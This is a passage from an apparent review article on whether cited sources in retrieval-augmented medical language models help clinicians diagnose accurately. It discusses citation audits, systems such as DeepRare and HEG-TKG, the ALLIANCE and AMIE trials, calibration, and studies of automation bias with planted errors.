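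A statement can be true even when the passage cited for it doesn't support it. Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge both the citations and the statements attached to them. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, the statement was still true 95.2% of the time, compared with 97.1% when the passage was relevant. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were further apart, at 85.3% and 94.0%. A doctor who finds that a cited passage is irrelevant still has no evidence for the claim, but if the model is a strong one, she has learned little about whether the claim is true.

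Some of these mismatches are hard to spot. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had given people 400 mg. The study was about how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe. A doctor skimming the abstract would see both "ibuprofen" and "400 mg" and might assume that the study supported the claim.

None of these audits covers the newest models. SourceCheckup's published results go up to GPT-4o, and Kim and colleagues traced citations only for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, although they measured the accuracy of several others, including GPT-5.4. Newer models may well cite better, but it would be rash to assume so, because support in the trial assessments was only slightly higher for GPT-5 than for the much older GPT-3.5. Setting GPT-5's reasoning to its minimum made a bigger difference, lowering support from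 65.5% to 55.9%.

### Papers the search missed

Measuring what a search has missed requires deciding beforehand what it should have found. Kim and colleagues took 100 patient questions and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and split expert answers to them into 1,924 "must-have" statements, each a fact that a good answer needs. Eighteen medical experts then traced these facts through a conventional RAG system, making 80,482 judgements.

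The system retrieved 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of them supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of questions none did. In the licensing-exam cases, which are closer to real diagnosis, 15.5% of passages were relevant, compared with 28.1% for the patients' questions. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of them in its answer.

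More evidence was lost when the models chose what to cite. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited about a quarter. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 31% of the must-have statements and those Llama cited covered 22%, compared with 41% for everything the search returned.

Models partly fill these gaps from memory, but retrieval also made them leave out things they would otherwise have said. When the search found no evidence for a must-have statement, Llama included that statement in 39.4% of its answers, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. GPT-4o's rate fell from 58.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it. A doctor reading a coherent answer with references has no reason to suspect that the model left out something it would have said without retrieval.

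Kim and colleagues then had the model reason about the question first and use that reasoning to search, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. On a set of published cases from *JAMA*, these changes together raised the share of relevant passages from 41.7% to 53.7% (in the top eight, a shorter list than before). But the number of cases in which the search found nothing relevant rose from five to six out of 27.

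Part of the reason is a limitation also seen in PULSE, which searches only for diagnoses it has already generated. In one child's case, the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common viral infection, so the search fetched papers on parvovirus. The child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and the evidence for it never reached the model.

These figures come from one fairly standard set-up, and a commercial product with licensed journals and a better search engine may miss less. Kim and colleagues argue that tools such as OpenEvidence need the same test, because evaluators have mostly looked at the quality of the tools' answers or the kind of references they return.

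### Good references for a wrong diagnosis

DeepRare has some of the best-scoring references of any diagnostic system. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, which *Nature* published in February 2026. It combines language models with more than 40 specialised tools and sources of medical knowledge. A doctor enters a description of the patient, a list of standardised symptom terms or genetic data, and DeepRare returns a ranked list of rare diseases with a trail of evidence for each.

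Ten senior physicians who specialise in rare diseases checked DeepRare's references in 180 cases. They judged 95.4% of the cited evidence to be reliable and directly relevant to its conclusions, according to Global Genes, a patient organisation. Most of the errors were either realistic-looking links that led nowhere or sources for a wrong diagnosis that DeepRare had made.

But a paper can be relevant to DeepRare's conclusion even when the conclusion is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues report that the system's first-listed diagnosis was correct in about 57% of cases (its top-1 accuracy). Suppose the 180 cases were typical, so that about 43% had a wrong first diagnosis. Even if all the bad references belonged to those cases, roughly nine in ten of the references attached to wrong diagnoses would still have passed the physicians' check. This calculation is rough, since the two figures may come from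 different cases and some references may concern diagnoses lower on the list. Still, a doctor could follow every link in a wrong answer and find nothing wrong with the references, as with the man whose immobilisation hypercalcaemia PULSE misdiagnosed as cancer.

### Storing each fact with its source

Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent bad citations by attaching a source to each fact before the language model writes anything. Their system, HEG-TKG, uses a knowledge graph, a database of labelled links between items such as diseases, symptoms and treatments. One link records that Gowers' sign, in which a child pushes up from the floor with their hands, appears at about age three to five in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The link includes the PubMed ID of a paper that reports this.

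The graph covers six nerve and muscle diseases, in three pairs that doctors easily confuse. For each question, the system retrieves the relevant links from the graph, and a language model, GPT-4.1, uses them to write the answer. Ahmed and colleagues extracted the graph's 6,316 links from PubMed records and clinical references, and graded each one. A link is "gold" if a curated reference and a separate paper agree on it, "silver" if several papers or several extraction models agree on it, and "bronze" if one model found it in one source. About 89% of the links the system retrieved in tests were bronze.

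They call the problem they set out to solve the "provenance gap", and define it for each answer as

$$G=\max(0,\; C - T\times r)$$

where *C* is the share of the expected clinical points that the answer covers, *T* is the share of its claims with a checkable citation and *r* is how reliable those citations are. An answer that covers everything and cites nothing has a gap of 1. Over 36 clinical scenarios, the average gap was 0.37 with the graph and 0.74 for GPT-4.1 alone, with similar coverage. All 203 PubMed IDs in the system's answers were real and from the right field.

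The paper's abstract reports 99% agreement between claims and sources. GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts they cited, and the 99% includes every claim that didn't contradict the cited abstract. Only 53% of the claims followed directly from the abstract, while 46% were on the same topic but went beyond it. Of the two claims that contradicted the abstract, one cited a review of the wrong disease, and the other gave a prevalence of 6% where the cited paper had 4.2%. If only claims that followed directly are counted, HEG-TKG doesn't look better than GPT-4o with web search did in SourceCheckup, although the two audits used different questions and judges.

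Only 37% of the claims in the answers have a citation. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a clinician can still trace the others because the system stores every link it gave the model. These stored links are useful for a later investigation, but they average 181 per scenario, too many for a doctor to check in two or three minutes.

They also gave GPT-4.1 much the same source texts as ordinary passages, but with the PubMed IDs removed. It produced no checkable citations, and they conclude that traceability needs a graph structure. But the model had no identifiers to cite. A fairer comparison would leave the IDs in, as many RAG systems do. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a system has to keep the identifier with the text at every step, because the model can't reliably supply it later.

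### Checking an answer one claim at a time

Another approach lets the model write its answer and then checks it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system for questions about cancer treatment that works in five steps:

1. Fetch the seven guideline passages most similar to the question and write an answer from them.
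2. Split the answer into atomic facts, the smallest claims that make sense by themselves. Answers had a median of seven.
3. Run a new search for each fact, and have the model mark the fact true or false against the seven passages that come back.
4. Rewrite the false ones and check them again, up to three times.
5. Rewrite the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Running a new search in step 3 gave better results than reusing the original passages. For the answer that misstated the 4% figure for giant cell arteritis, step 2 would isolate the claim that 4% of patients with normal blood tests have the disease. A search on that exact claim should find the original abstract, and step 4 would correct the claim to say that 4% of patients with the disease have normal blood tests.

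Medically trained raters compared the answers before and after checking by GPT-4o:

| Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board | 50% | 7.5% | 46% |
| 65 on neurology | 7.7% | 3% | 52% |

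The tumour-board result is the most encouraging, because those are real patients whose cases no guideline answers directly, but it rests on the judgement of one supervised rater. On every set that the system hadn't been tuned on, about half of the false facts went undetected. The abstract's headline figure of 80% of hallucinations detected comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o caught 50%, 38% and 25% on the three cancer sets, though hallucinations were so rare (1–2% of facts) that each of these percentages depends on a few cases.

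Checking uses around ten times as much text processing as writing the answer. For strong models, some of the benefit may have little to do with sources. On a separate test of how well answers follow guidelines, GPT-4o's score rose by 1.1 points with atomic fact-checking and by 2.9 when it criticised and revised its own answer. Small models gained more from the fact-checking. Unlike self-criticism, fact-checking also gives the doctor a passage to read. The system's best method for choosing that passage ranked the correct one first in 75% of cases and in the top three in 92%.

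Atomic fact-checking mainly works for level 1 and part of level 2. It checks each claim against sources separately, so an answer made up of true claims passes even if together they don't support the diagnosis.

### Does retrieval make answers more correct?

It depends on how much the model already knows. Kim and colleagues ran four models on 1,278 published cases from *JAMA*, each with a multiple-choice question, and compared each model with and without retrieval:

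| Model | Change with conventional RAG | Change with enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The first three figures for conventional RAG could be due to chance, but conventional RAG lowered the accuracy of six out of nine models on five sets of medical exam questions. The strongest model lost the most accuracy with conventional RAG, and even the improved version did not help it. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in the collections being searched, so the retrieved passages add little, while an irrelevant passage can still mislead the model.

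Retrieval did help a weak model with a more realistic task. Given 2,019 real dermatology records and no list of options, Llama-3.1-8B ranked a correct diagnosis first 10.5 percentage points more often with enhanced RAG. GPT-5.4 was not tested because the patients' records had to stay within the hospital's own systems. That restriction is common, which is one reason results for small models still matter.

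The exam questions and published cases also leave out the situations where retrieval should be most useful, such as a guideline that changed last month or a hospital's own protocol. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that both GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini did substantially better when given relevant context, which suggests that good evidence can help a strong model if the search finds it.

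Comparisons of finished products are harder to interpret. In a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two specialised tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three tests. On licensing-exam questions, the best of them scored 97.4%, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On simulated health conversations, the top score was 88.0%, against 62.6% and 61.3%.

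*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The study's peer reviewers pointed out that the general models may have been trained on the answers to the first two tests. The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians, and three physicians ranked each response without knowing which system had written it. This is the most convincing part of the study, although the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi notes that such rankings favour models that write fluently. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had sought access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped develop that study and paid the physicians who rated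 the answers.

Neither study can determine whether retrieval helps, because the products differ in their underlying models as well as their searches. The physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study ranked answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, but not on whether the references supported the answers.

Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, tested diagnosis on 60 vignettes, which are written patient cases used for testing outside real care. The vignettes featured rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. OpenEvidence listed the exact diagnosis first in 21 cases (35.0%), ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 16 (26.7%), and Prof. Valmed, a retrieval system certified as a medical device in Europe, in 14 (23.3%). No difference between any two of these systems was statistically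 significant. In an earlier study, the older ChatGPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis first in 40.0% of the same vignettes.

The three systems differed much more in their references than in their accuracy. OpenEvidence consistently gave relevant references, ChatGPT gave none, and Prof. Valmed often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, many of them drug information sheets. Prof. Valmed's certification had not guaranteed useful citations, and a doctor could not have ranked the systems by accuracy from their references.

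Some clinicians already use the two kinds of tool for different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases. This fits the evidence on accuracy reasonably well, but he may have the fewest references to check when he is least sure of the answer.

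## Do retrieved sources make clinicians more accurate and better judges of their own certainty?

The citation audits judged how well sources supported the model's answers, not whether clinicians reached the right diagnosis. A doctor may still make the wrong diagnosis after reading a well-supported answer, or think of a condition she had missed after reading a badly supported one. To measure the effect of retrieved sources, researchers have to give them to clinicians and score the clinicians' diagnoses, which they have seldom done. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

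The most relevant trials used written cases. They suggest that clinicians do better with a language model than with no aid, but are hardly better at naming the right diagnosis first than with an ordinary search. In the one trial that compared confidence with accuracy, the physicians started out overconfident, and their confidence then rose more than their accuracy did.

### A certified system against ordinary searching

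Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues ran that trial, ALLIANCE, with 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway. It tested Prof. Valmed, the certified retrieval system. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatology specialists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

Each physician worked through three vignettes taken from published case reports. One described a 61-year-old man with ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. He had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the eyes and inner ear. The other two patients had dermatomyositis, which inflames the skin and muscles, and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that causes bouts of fever and pain. The physicians listed up to three diagnoses and stated their confidence, first unaided and then with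 help. Half of them were randomly assigned to use Prof. Valmed. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the other half could use any resource they liked, such as the reference work UpToDate, but not language models. The registered plan was for reviewers to score the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

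| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Top-1 accuracy after help, the main result, was nearly identical in the two groups. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference. The percentages are consistent with groups of 42 and 40 physicians, in which case correct answers rose from 28 to 42 in each group. If Knitza and colleagues had tested only the physicians with Prof. Valmed, this 50% increase would have looked like a success for the system, but the control group improved just as much with an ordinary search.

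The trial is too small to prove that the two kinds of help are equally good. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that Prof. Valmed could be anywhere from 14 percentage points worse to 10 points better. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats three answers from one physician as independent. The ten-point advantage on the list of three could also be due to chance (p = 0.291). The trial covered only three diseases, and a system could score quite differently on three others.

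The reduction in time was large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it raises doubt about how much physicians checked. In 94 seconds, a physician has to read the case, consult the system, read its reply and decide on a diagnosis. Opening one abstract to confirm one number about giant cell arteritis took perhaps a minute, so physicians had little time for even one check at level 1, and almost none to consider whether the evidence fitted the patient.

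Physicians using Prof. Valmed also scored about the same as the system did alone. They listed the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases and among their top three in 49.2%, compared with 33.3% and 47.6% for the system. These similar averages don't prove that the physicians copied its answers, because they could have corrected some of its errors and introduced about as many of their own. But Knitza and colleagues also looked at how often physicians followed the system when it was wrong. In what they label an exploratory analysis, they describe overreliance as substantial and underreliance as uncommon. MedPage Today reports that about two-thirds of the physicians called the system trustworthy and over 80% would use it again, but only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it.

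ALLIANCE is better evidence about Prof. Valmed than about retrieval in general. When Kremer and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, its references often seemed unrelated to the case, so a physician who did open them would probably have found little to change her mind. A system with better references might have helped more, or it might have made a wrong answer more persuasive.

### Evidence for every option, but no answer

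Wind and colleagues used their system's cited reports on radiology questions mainly to test language models, but they also gave them to a radiologist with seven years' experience. The radiologist first answered all 104 questions unaided and got 53 right (51%), then got 71 right (68%) with the reports.

The reports presented evidence on each option and left the choice to the radiologist. For a patient with a mass in the left atrium of the heart, for instance, the report had a section on each of four possible causes, with the findings for and against it and links to Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site. The report's conclusion was meant to stay neutral.

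Showing evidence without an answer is a distinct condition because the clinician has no answer to defer to. A clinician who sees "cardiac myxoma" at the top of the screen can accept it and read the evidence as confirmation, but one who sees four sets of evidence has to do at least part of the level 3 work of weighing one diagnosis against another. The doctor who reviewed the man with high calcium would have been much better off with a page on immobilisation beside the page on cancer than with six abstracts on cancer.

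However, the radiologist read summaries rather than raw sources. Wind and colleagues describe the gain as possible "even in the absence of language model synthesis", but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had searched the site, chosen what to keep and written the sections. A summary can favour one option through what it includes, even without naming the answer. The search also had an advantage it would not have in a clinic: the correct diagnosis was always one of the options, so the system always looked it up. PULSE and similar systems have to generate the diagnosis before they can look it up.

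The totals don't show how many answers went from right to wrong after the radiologist read the reports, but we can guess from the reported p-value of 0.010. It fits an exact McNemar test, which counts only answers that changed between right and wrong, if about 31 became right and about 13 became wrong. On a second set of 65 questions from a German hospital's board-exam material, the radiologist's accuracy rose from 74% to 85%, and the p-value of 0.065 fits 9 answers becoming right and 2 becoming wrong. If these estimates are right, neutral evidence still led the radiologist to abandon about a quarter of the initially correct answers on the first set.

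The reports evidently contained information that this radiologist lacked and could use, even though the radiologist judged the material clinically relevant for fewer than half of the questions. But results from one reader can't show how much radiologists in general would gain. Testing the same person on a thousand more questions would measure their benefit very precisely, but another radiologist might know more to begin with, read faster, or trust the reports less. The small p-value doesn't account for these differences because it reflects the number of questions, not the number of radiologists.

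The before-and-after design causes a further problem. The radiologist saw each question twice, and a second look can improve an answer by itself. There was also no comparison with an ordinary search. The control group in ALLIANCE gained almost 12 points from conventional resources, so some or all of the radiologist's 17-point gain might have come from half an hour on Radiopaedia without a language model. (The radiologist was also a co-author of the paper and had rated the models' answers for it, which is one more reason to repeat the experiment with outsiders.)

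ALLIANCE had 82 readers but only three cases, whereas the radiology experiment had 104 cases but only one reader.

### Longer lists of possibilities

A larger study avoids both weaknesses, but the system it tested did not show retrieved sources. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model trained further on medical questions, conversations and notes. Twenty US generalist physicians, all board-certified in internal medicine, worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians read each case, and each wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One then revised theirs with access to internet search and standard medical resources, and the other also had access to AMIE through a chat window.

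The clinicians put the correct diagnosis first in 15.9% of cases before any help, 24.3% with search and 25.2% with AMIE, much the same pattern as in ALLIANCE. AMIE's advantage over search was larger for the first ten diagnoses, which included the correct one in 33.6% of cases before help, 44.5% with search and 51.8% with AMIE. With AMIE, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 11 lost it, compared with 37 and 12 with search.

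So the main benefit was in suggesting conditions that the clinicians had not considered. List length probably explains some of this benefit, since lists written with AMIE averaged 7.6 entries and those written with search averaged 6.9, and a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis. But raters also judged the AMIE-assisted lists more appropriate and more complete. A clinician who adds the right diagnosis in seventh place hasn't solved the case, but she may now order the test that confirms it.

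AMIE didn't save time: clinicians took a little over seven minutes per case whether they had AMIE or only search. Those with AMIE typically asked it two questions and, though free to search as well, used other tools in fewer than 5% of tasks. Those with only search used UpToDate in 34% of tasks, Google in 30% and PubMed in 22%. Given a fluent answer, clinicians almost entirely stopped consulting the literature, even though some of the cases were among the hardest published and no patients were waiting. This is perhaps the best argument for putting sources beside the answer, because clinicians apparently won't look for them, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would read them.

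In interviews after the study, clinicians said they had discarded AMIE's suggestions when they thought them wrong or irrelevant. They also tended to stay close to the list they had written before seeing AMIE. Both habits would help explain why AMIE alone still did better than clinicians who used it, with the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases.

Earlier work had already raised doubt that access to a model is enough. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reports a randomised trial in which family, internal and emergency medicine physicians with a language model did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. Less experienced users may benefit more. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, reports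 a randomised trial in which a language model improved students' diagnostic reasoning.

### Being sure and being right

Accuracy is only part of what a doctor needs from the evidence. She also has to know how far to trust the diagnosis she has reached, because that decides whether she treats, orders another test or asks a colleague. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A clinician is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

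$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Of all the diagnoses she calls 70% likely, 70% turn out to be correct.

Overconfidence is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For example, a clinician who is 70% confident on average but right in 35% of cases is overconfident by 35 percentage points. Over 100 cases, she would expect about 70 correct diagnoses and get 35.

That average can describe very different doctors. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 35 of 100 cases correctly. One says "70%" every time. The other says "100%" for the 35 cases she has right and "54%" for the 65 she has wrong, which also averages about 70%. They are equally overconfident on average, but the second would catch all her errors if she sought a second opinion whenever she felt only 54% sure. The first doctor's confidence would not help her decide which cases to take to a colleague.

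The Brier score reflects both how accurate clinicians are and how well they judge their own certainty. It is the average, across cases, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% every time | 70% | 70% | 35 points | 0.35 |
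| Tells her errors apart | 100% | 54% | 35 points | 0.19 |
| Says 35% every time | 35% | 35% | 0 points | 0.23 |

For the first doctor, the sum is 0.35 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.35. The third doctor in the table is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one. A trial of retrieved evidence should therefore report whether clinicians became more confident specifically in the diagnoses they got right, as well as whether their average confidence moved closer to their accuracy.

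More confidence is a gain if the clinician had too little. Suppose a doctor's diagnoses are right half the time, but she is only 30% sure of them. If a good cohort study raises her confidence to 50% without changing any of her diagnoses, she is better calibrated, and some of her patients will avoid a redundant scan or get treatment a few days earlier. More confidence is also a gain if her accuracy rises with it.

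Retrieved evidence does harm when it makes a doctor surer of diagnoses that are no more likely to be right. Say a doctor is right in 35% of cases and orders a confirming test whenever she is less than 60% sure. At 50% confidence, she orders the test. If she then reads six abstracts that agree with the model and her confidence rises to 70%, she skips it, although 65% of such diagnoses are still wrong. For the man with the broken pelvis, this could mean a search for a lung tumour without anyone measuring his PTHrP. Her top-1 accuracy would be the same as before she read the abstracts, so a trial that measured only accuracy would not detect this harm.

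ALLIANCE measured accuracy and confidence, and the physicians were overconfident throughout. In the Prof. Valmed group, average confidence rose from 39% before help to 57% afterwards, while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap between them widened from 17 to 24 points. Knitza and colleagues conclude that diagnostic support "may increase confidence more readily than correctness".

MedPage Today reports the same pattern in the control group, where physicians used conventional resources, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups. This makes the language model less likely to be the cause. Looking something up seems to make physicians overconfident whichever tool they use. One likely reason is that doctors look up a disease because of the patient's findings, so its description nearly always matches the patient in some respects. Each match feels like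 confirmation, even when several other diseases would match equally well. If so, adding references to an answer wouldn't correct the overconfidence unless they included evidence for the alternatives.

The gap could be much smaller for pneumonia, because people are generally more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and all three vignettes were hard for physicians who mostly weren't rheumatologists. The averages don't show whether confidence rose more for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. If it did, the physicians might have become better at recognising their errors while becoming more overconfident overall, as with the doctor who says 100% and 54%.

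The other studies give little to compare this with. McDuff and colleagues report from interviews that clinicians felt more confident in their lists after using AMIE, but they did not match that confidence to whether each list was right. Wind and colleagues compared only the radiologist's accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, surveyed clinicians' confidence in a test of different workflows for using a model. For retrieval in particular, the evidence on calibration is limited to one trial of one product on three cases.

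### Separating the sources from the answer

None of these studies isolates the effect of showing sources. In ALLIANCE, the physicians saw an answer and references together, while the controls saw neither but could search for themselves. The AMIE study compared a model's answer, without retrieved references, to a search. The study of the radiologist compared evidence without an answer to no help at all. If physicians in ALLIANCE had done much better with Prof. Valmed, the answers alone might have explained the improvement. They did not do much better, which could mean that the references were useless, or that the references helped some physicians reject bad answers while the answers misled others.

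Comparing the studies doesn't answer the question either, because their tasks were too different. The radiologist, who gained 17 points, was choosing between four options, while the Prof. Valmed group, which gained 11, had to name a rare disease without a list to choose from.

A trial that separated the two would need four groups working on the same cases:

| | No answer shown | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
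| No sources shown | The case alone | The model's answer |
| Sources shown | The retrieved evidence | The answer and the evidence |

The researchers would generate the answers and evidence once and store them, so that every clinician in a group saw the same material. The most useful comparison would be between clinicians who see an answer with its evidence and those who see the same answer alone, because any difference must then come from the sources. Comparing clinicians who see the case and the evidence with those who see only the case would show how sources affect clinicians who have no answer to defer to. If sources helped these clinicians a lot but hardly helped those who also saw an answer, the most likely explanation would be that the answer had stopped the latter from using the sources.

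The researchers would have to report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because average accuracy can rise even as clinicians catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right in 70 of 100 cases. Clinicians who see only its answer are right in 56 of those 70 cases and in 15 of the other 30, for a total of 71. Clinicians who also see the sources are right in 65 of the 70 but only 9 of the 30, for a total of 74. Showing the sources raises accuracy by three points by making clinicians defer more to the model, and they miss 21 of its 30 errors instead of 15. The researchers would also have to include enough wrong answers to measure accuracy on those cases properly, as trials with planted errors such as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* do.

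It would be worth adding a fifth group of clinicians who see the same answer with genuine references on the wrong subject, similar to the drug information sheets from Prof. Valmed. If their confidence rose as much as that of clinicians with relevant references, then seeing citations would be enough to raise confidence, whatever their content. A log of which links each clinician opened would help confirm this. Clinicians should also rate their confidence in every diagnosis before and after seeing the answer, so that the researchers can calculate how well those ratings separate right diagnoses from wrong ones.

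The PRECISE trial comes fairly close to testing part of this question. *OpenEvidence's PRECISE Trial*, a blog post that the vendor iatroX published before there were results, describes a comparison of physicians' reasoning when they use OpenEvidence, which retrieves its sources, and when they use GPT-4. The trial also measures confidence. The two products differ in their models, training and writing style, so better results with OpenEvidence would not show that its references were the reason. A cleaner test would compare OpenEvidence with and without its references.

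Sample size is probably the biggest obstacle. A trial needs about 1,470 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 35% to 40%. The true number is somewhat higher because answers from the same clinician tend to resemble each other. ALLIANCE had around 120 per group. If each clinician worked through 12 cases, the four-group version would need nearly 500 clinicians.

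## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Clinicians often miss a model's errors. Researchers have planted errors in the advice they gave clinicians, or asked clinicians to find errors a model had made, and the clinicians missed a large share of both, though some had trained to use AI critically and some were very experienced. But hardly any were given cited sources to check, so most of these studies show how clinicians handle a wrong answer when they have only the answer and the case.

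### Errors planted in three of six cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult conventional resources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

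*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and blood antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited the result of an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the case included no electromyogram. A physician could have caught this error by rereading the case, without searching the literature.

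Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored it on the diagnoses listed, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps recommended. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. Top-1 accuracy was 90.5% and 76.1%. (Ashoo gives the trial's result as 90% and 76%, which is top-1 accuracy and not the main score.)

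These averages understate the effect of bad recommendations, because the group given flawed advice received sound advice in half of its cases. If those physicians did as well on their three cases with sound advice as the other group did overall, they listed the right diagnosis first only about 62% of the time on the three with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest from the journal's publisher, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice didn't affect the rest, the physicians who consulted ChatGPT were right about half the time when it was wrong. This estimate is rough, since the six cases may not have been equally hard.

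Haste doesn't explain it. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, about eight times what physicians using Prof. Valmed took in ALLIANCE. Ashoo concludes that the AI training made no difference either, but the trial can't show that. Everyone took the course, as Bihorac points out, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. (Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

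### Automation bias or ordinary bad information?

Qazi and colleagues call their result automation bias. They had chosen that interpretation in the trial's registration, Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, where they planned to treat a larger gap in scores as a stronger bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the gap shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. Some physicians would presumably also follow a wrong suggestion in a neurologist's referral letter, and nobody would call that automation bias.

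The trial can't show whether the bad advice did harm, because both groups read advice from ChatGPT and no group worked without it. If physicians working alone would have got 62% of those three cases right, the bad advice did no harm, and the whole gap between the groups is due to the good advice.

To distinguish between the two readings, researchers would need to give the same wrong text to two groups of clinicians, telling one that an AI wrote it and the other that a specialist did, and give a third group no advice. If Qazi and colleagues are right, clinicians who believe an AI wrote the text will make more errors than those who believe a specialist did. If the reply is right, those two groups will make about the same number of errors, and both will make more than the third.

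Recording each diagnosis both before and after the advice would help. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this design with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but some physicians saw it as an AI prediction and others as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. With wrong advice, the same design would give the misleading rate, the share of a clinician's initially right diagnoses that become wrong after the clinician sees the output.

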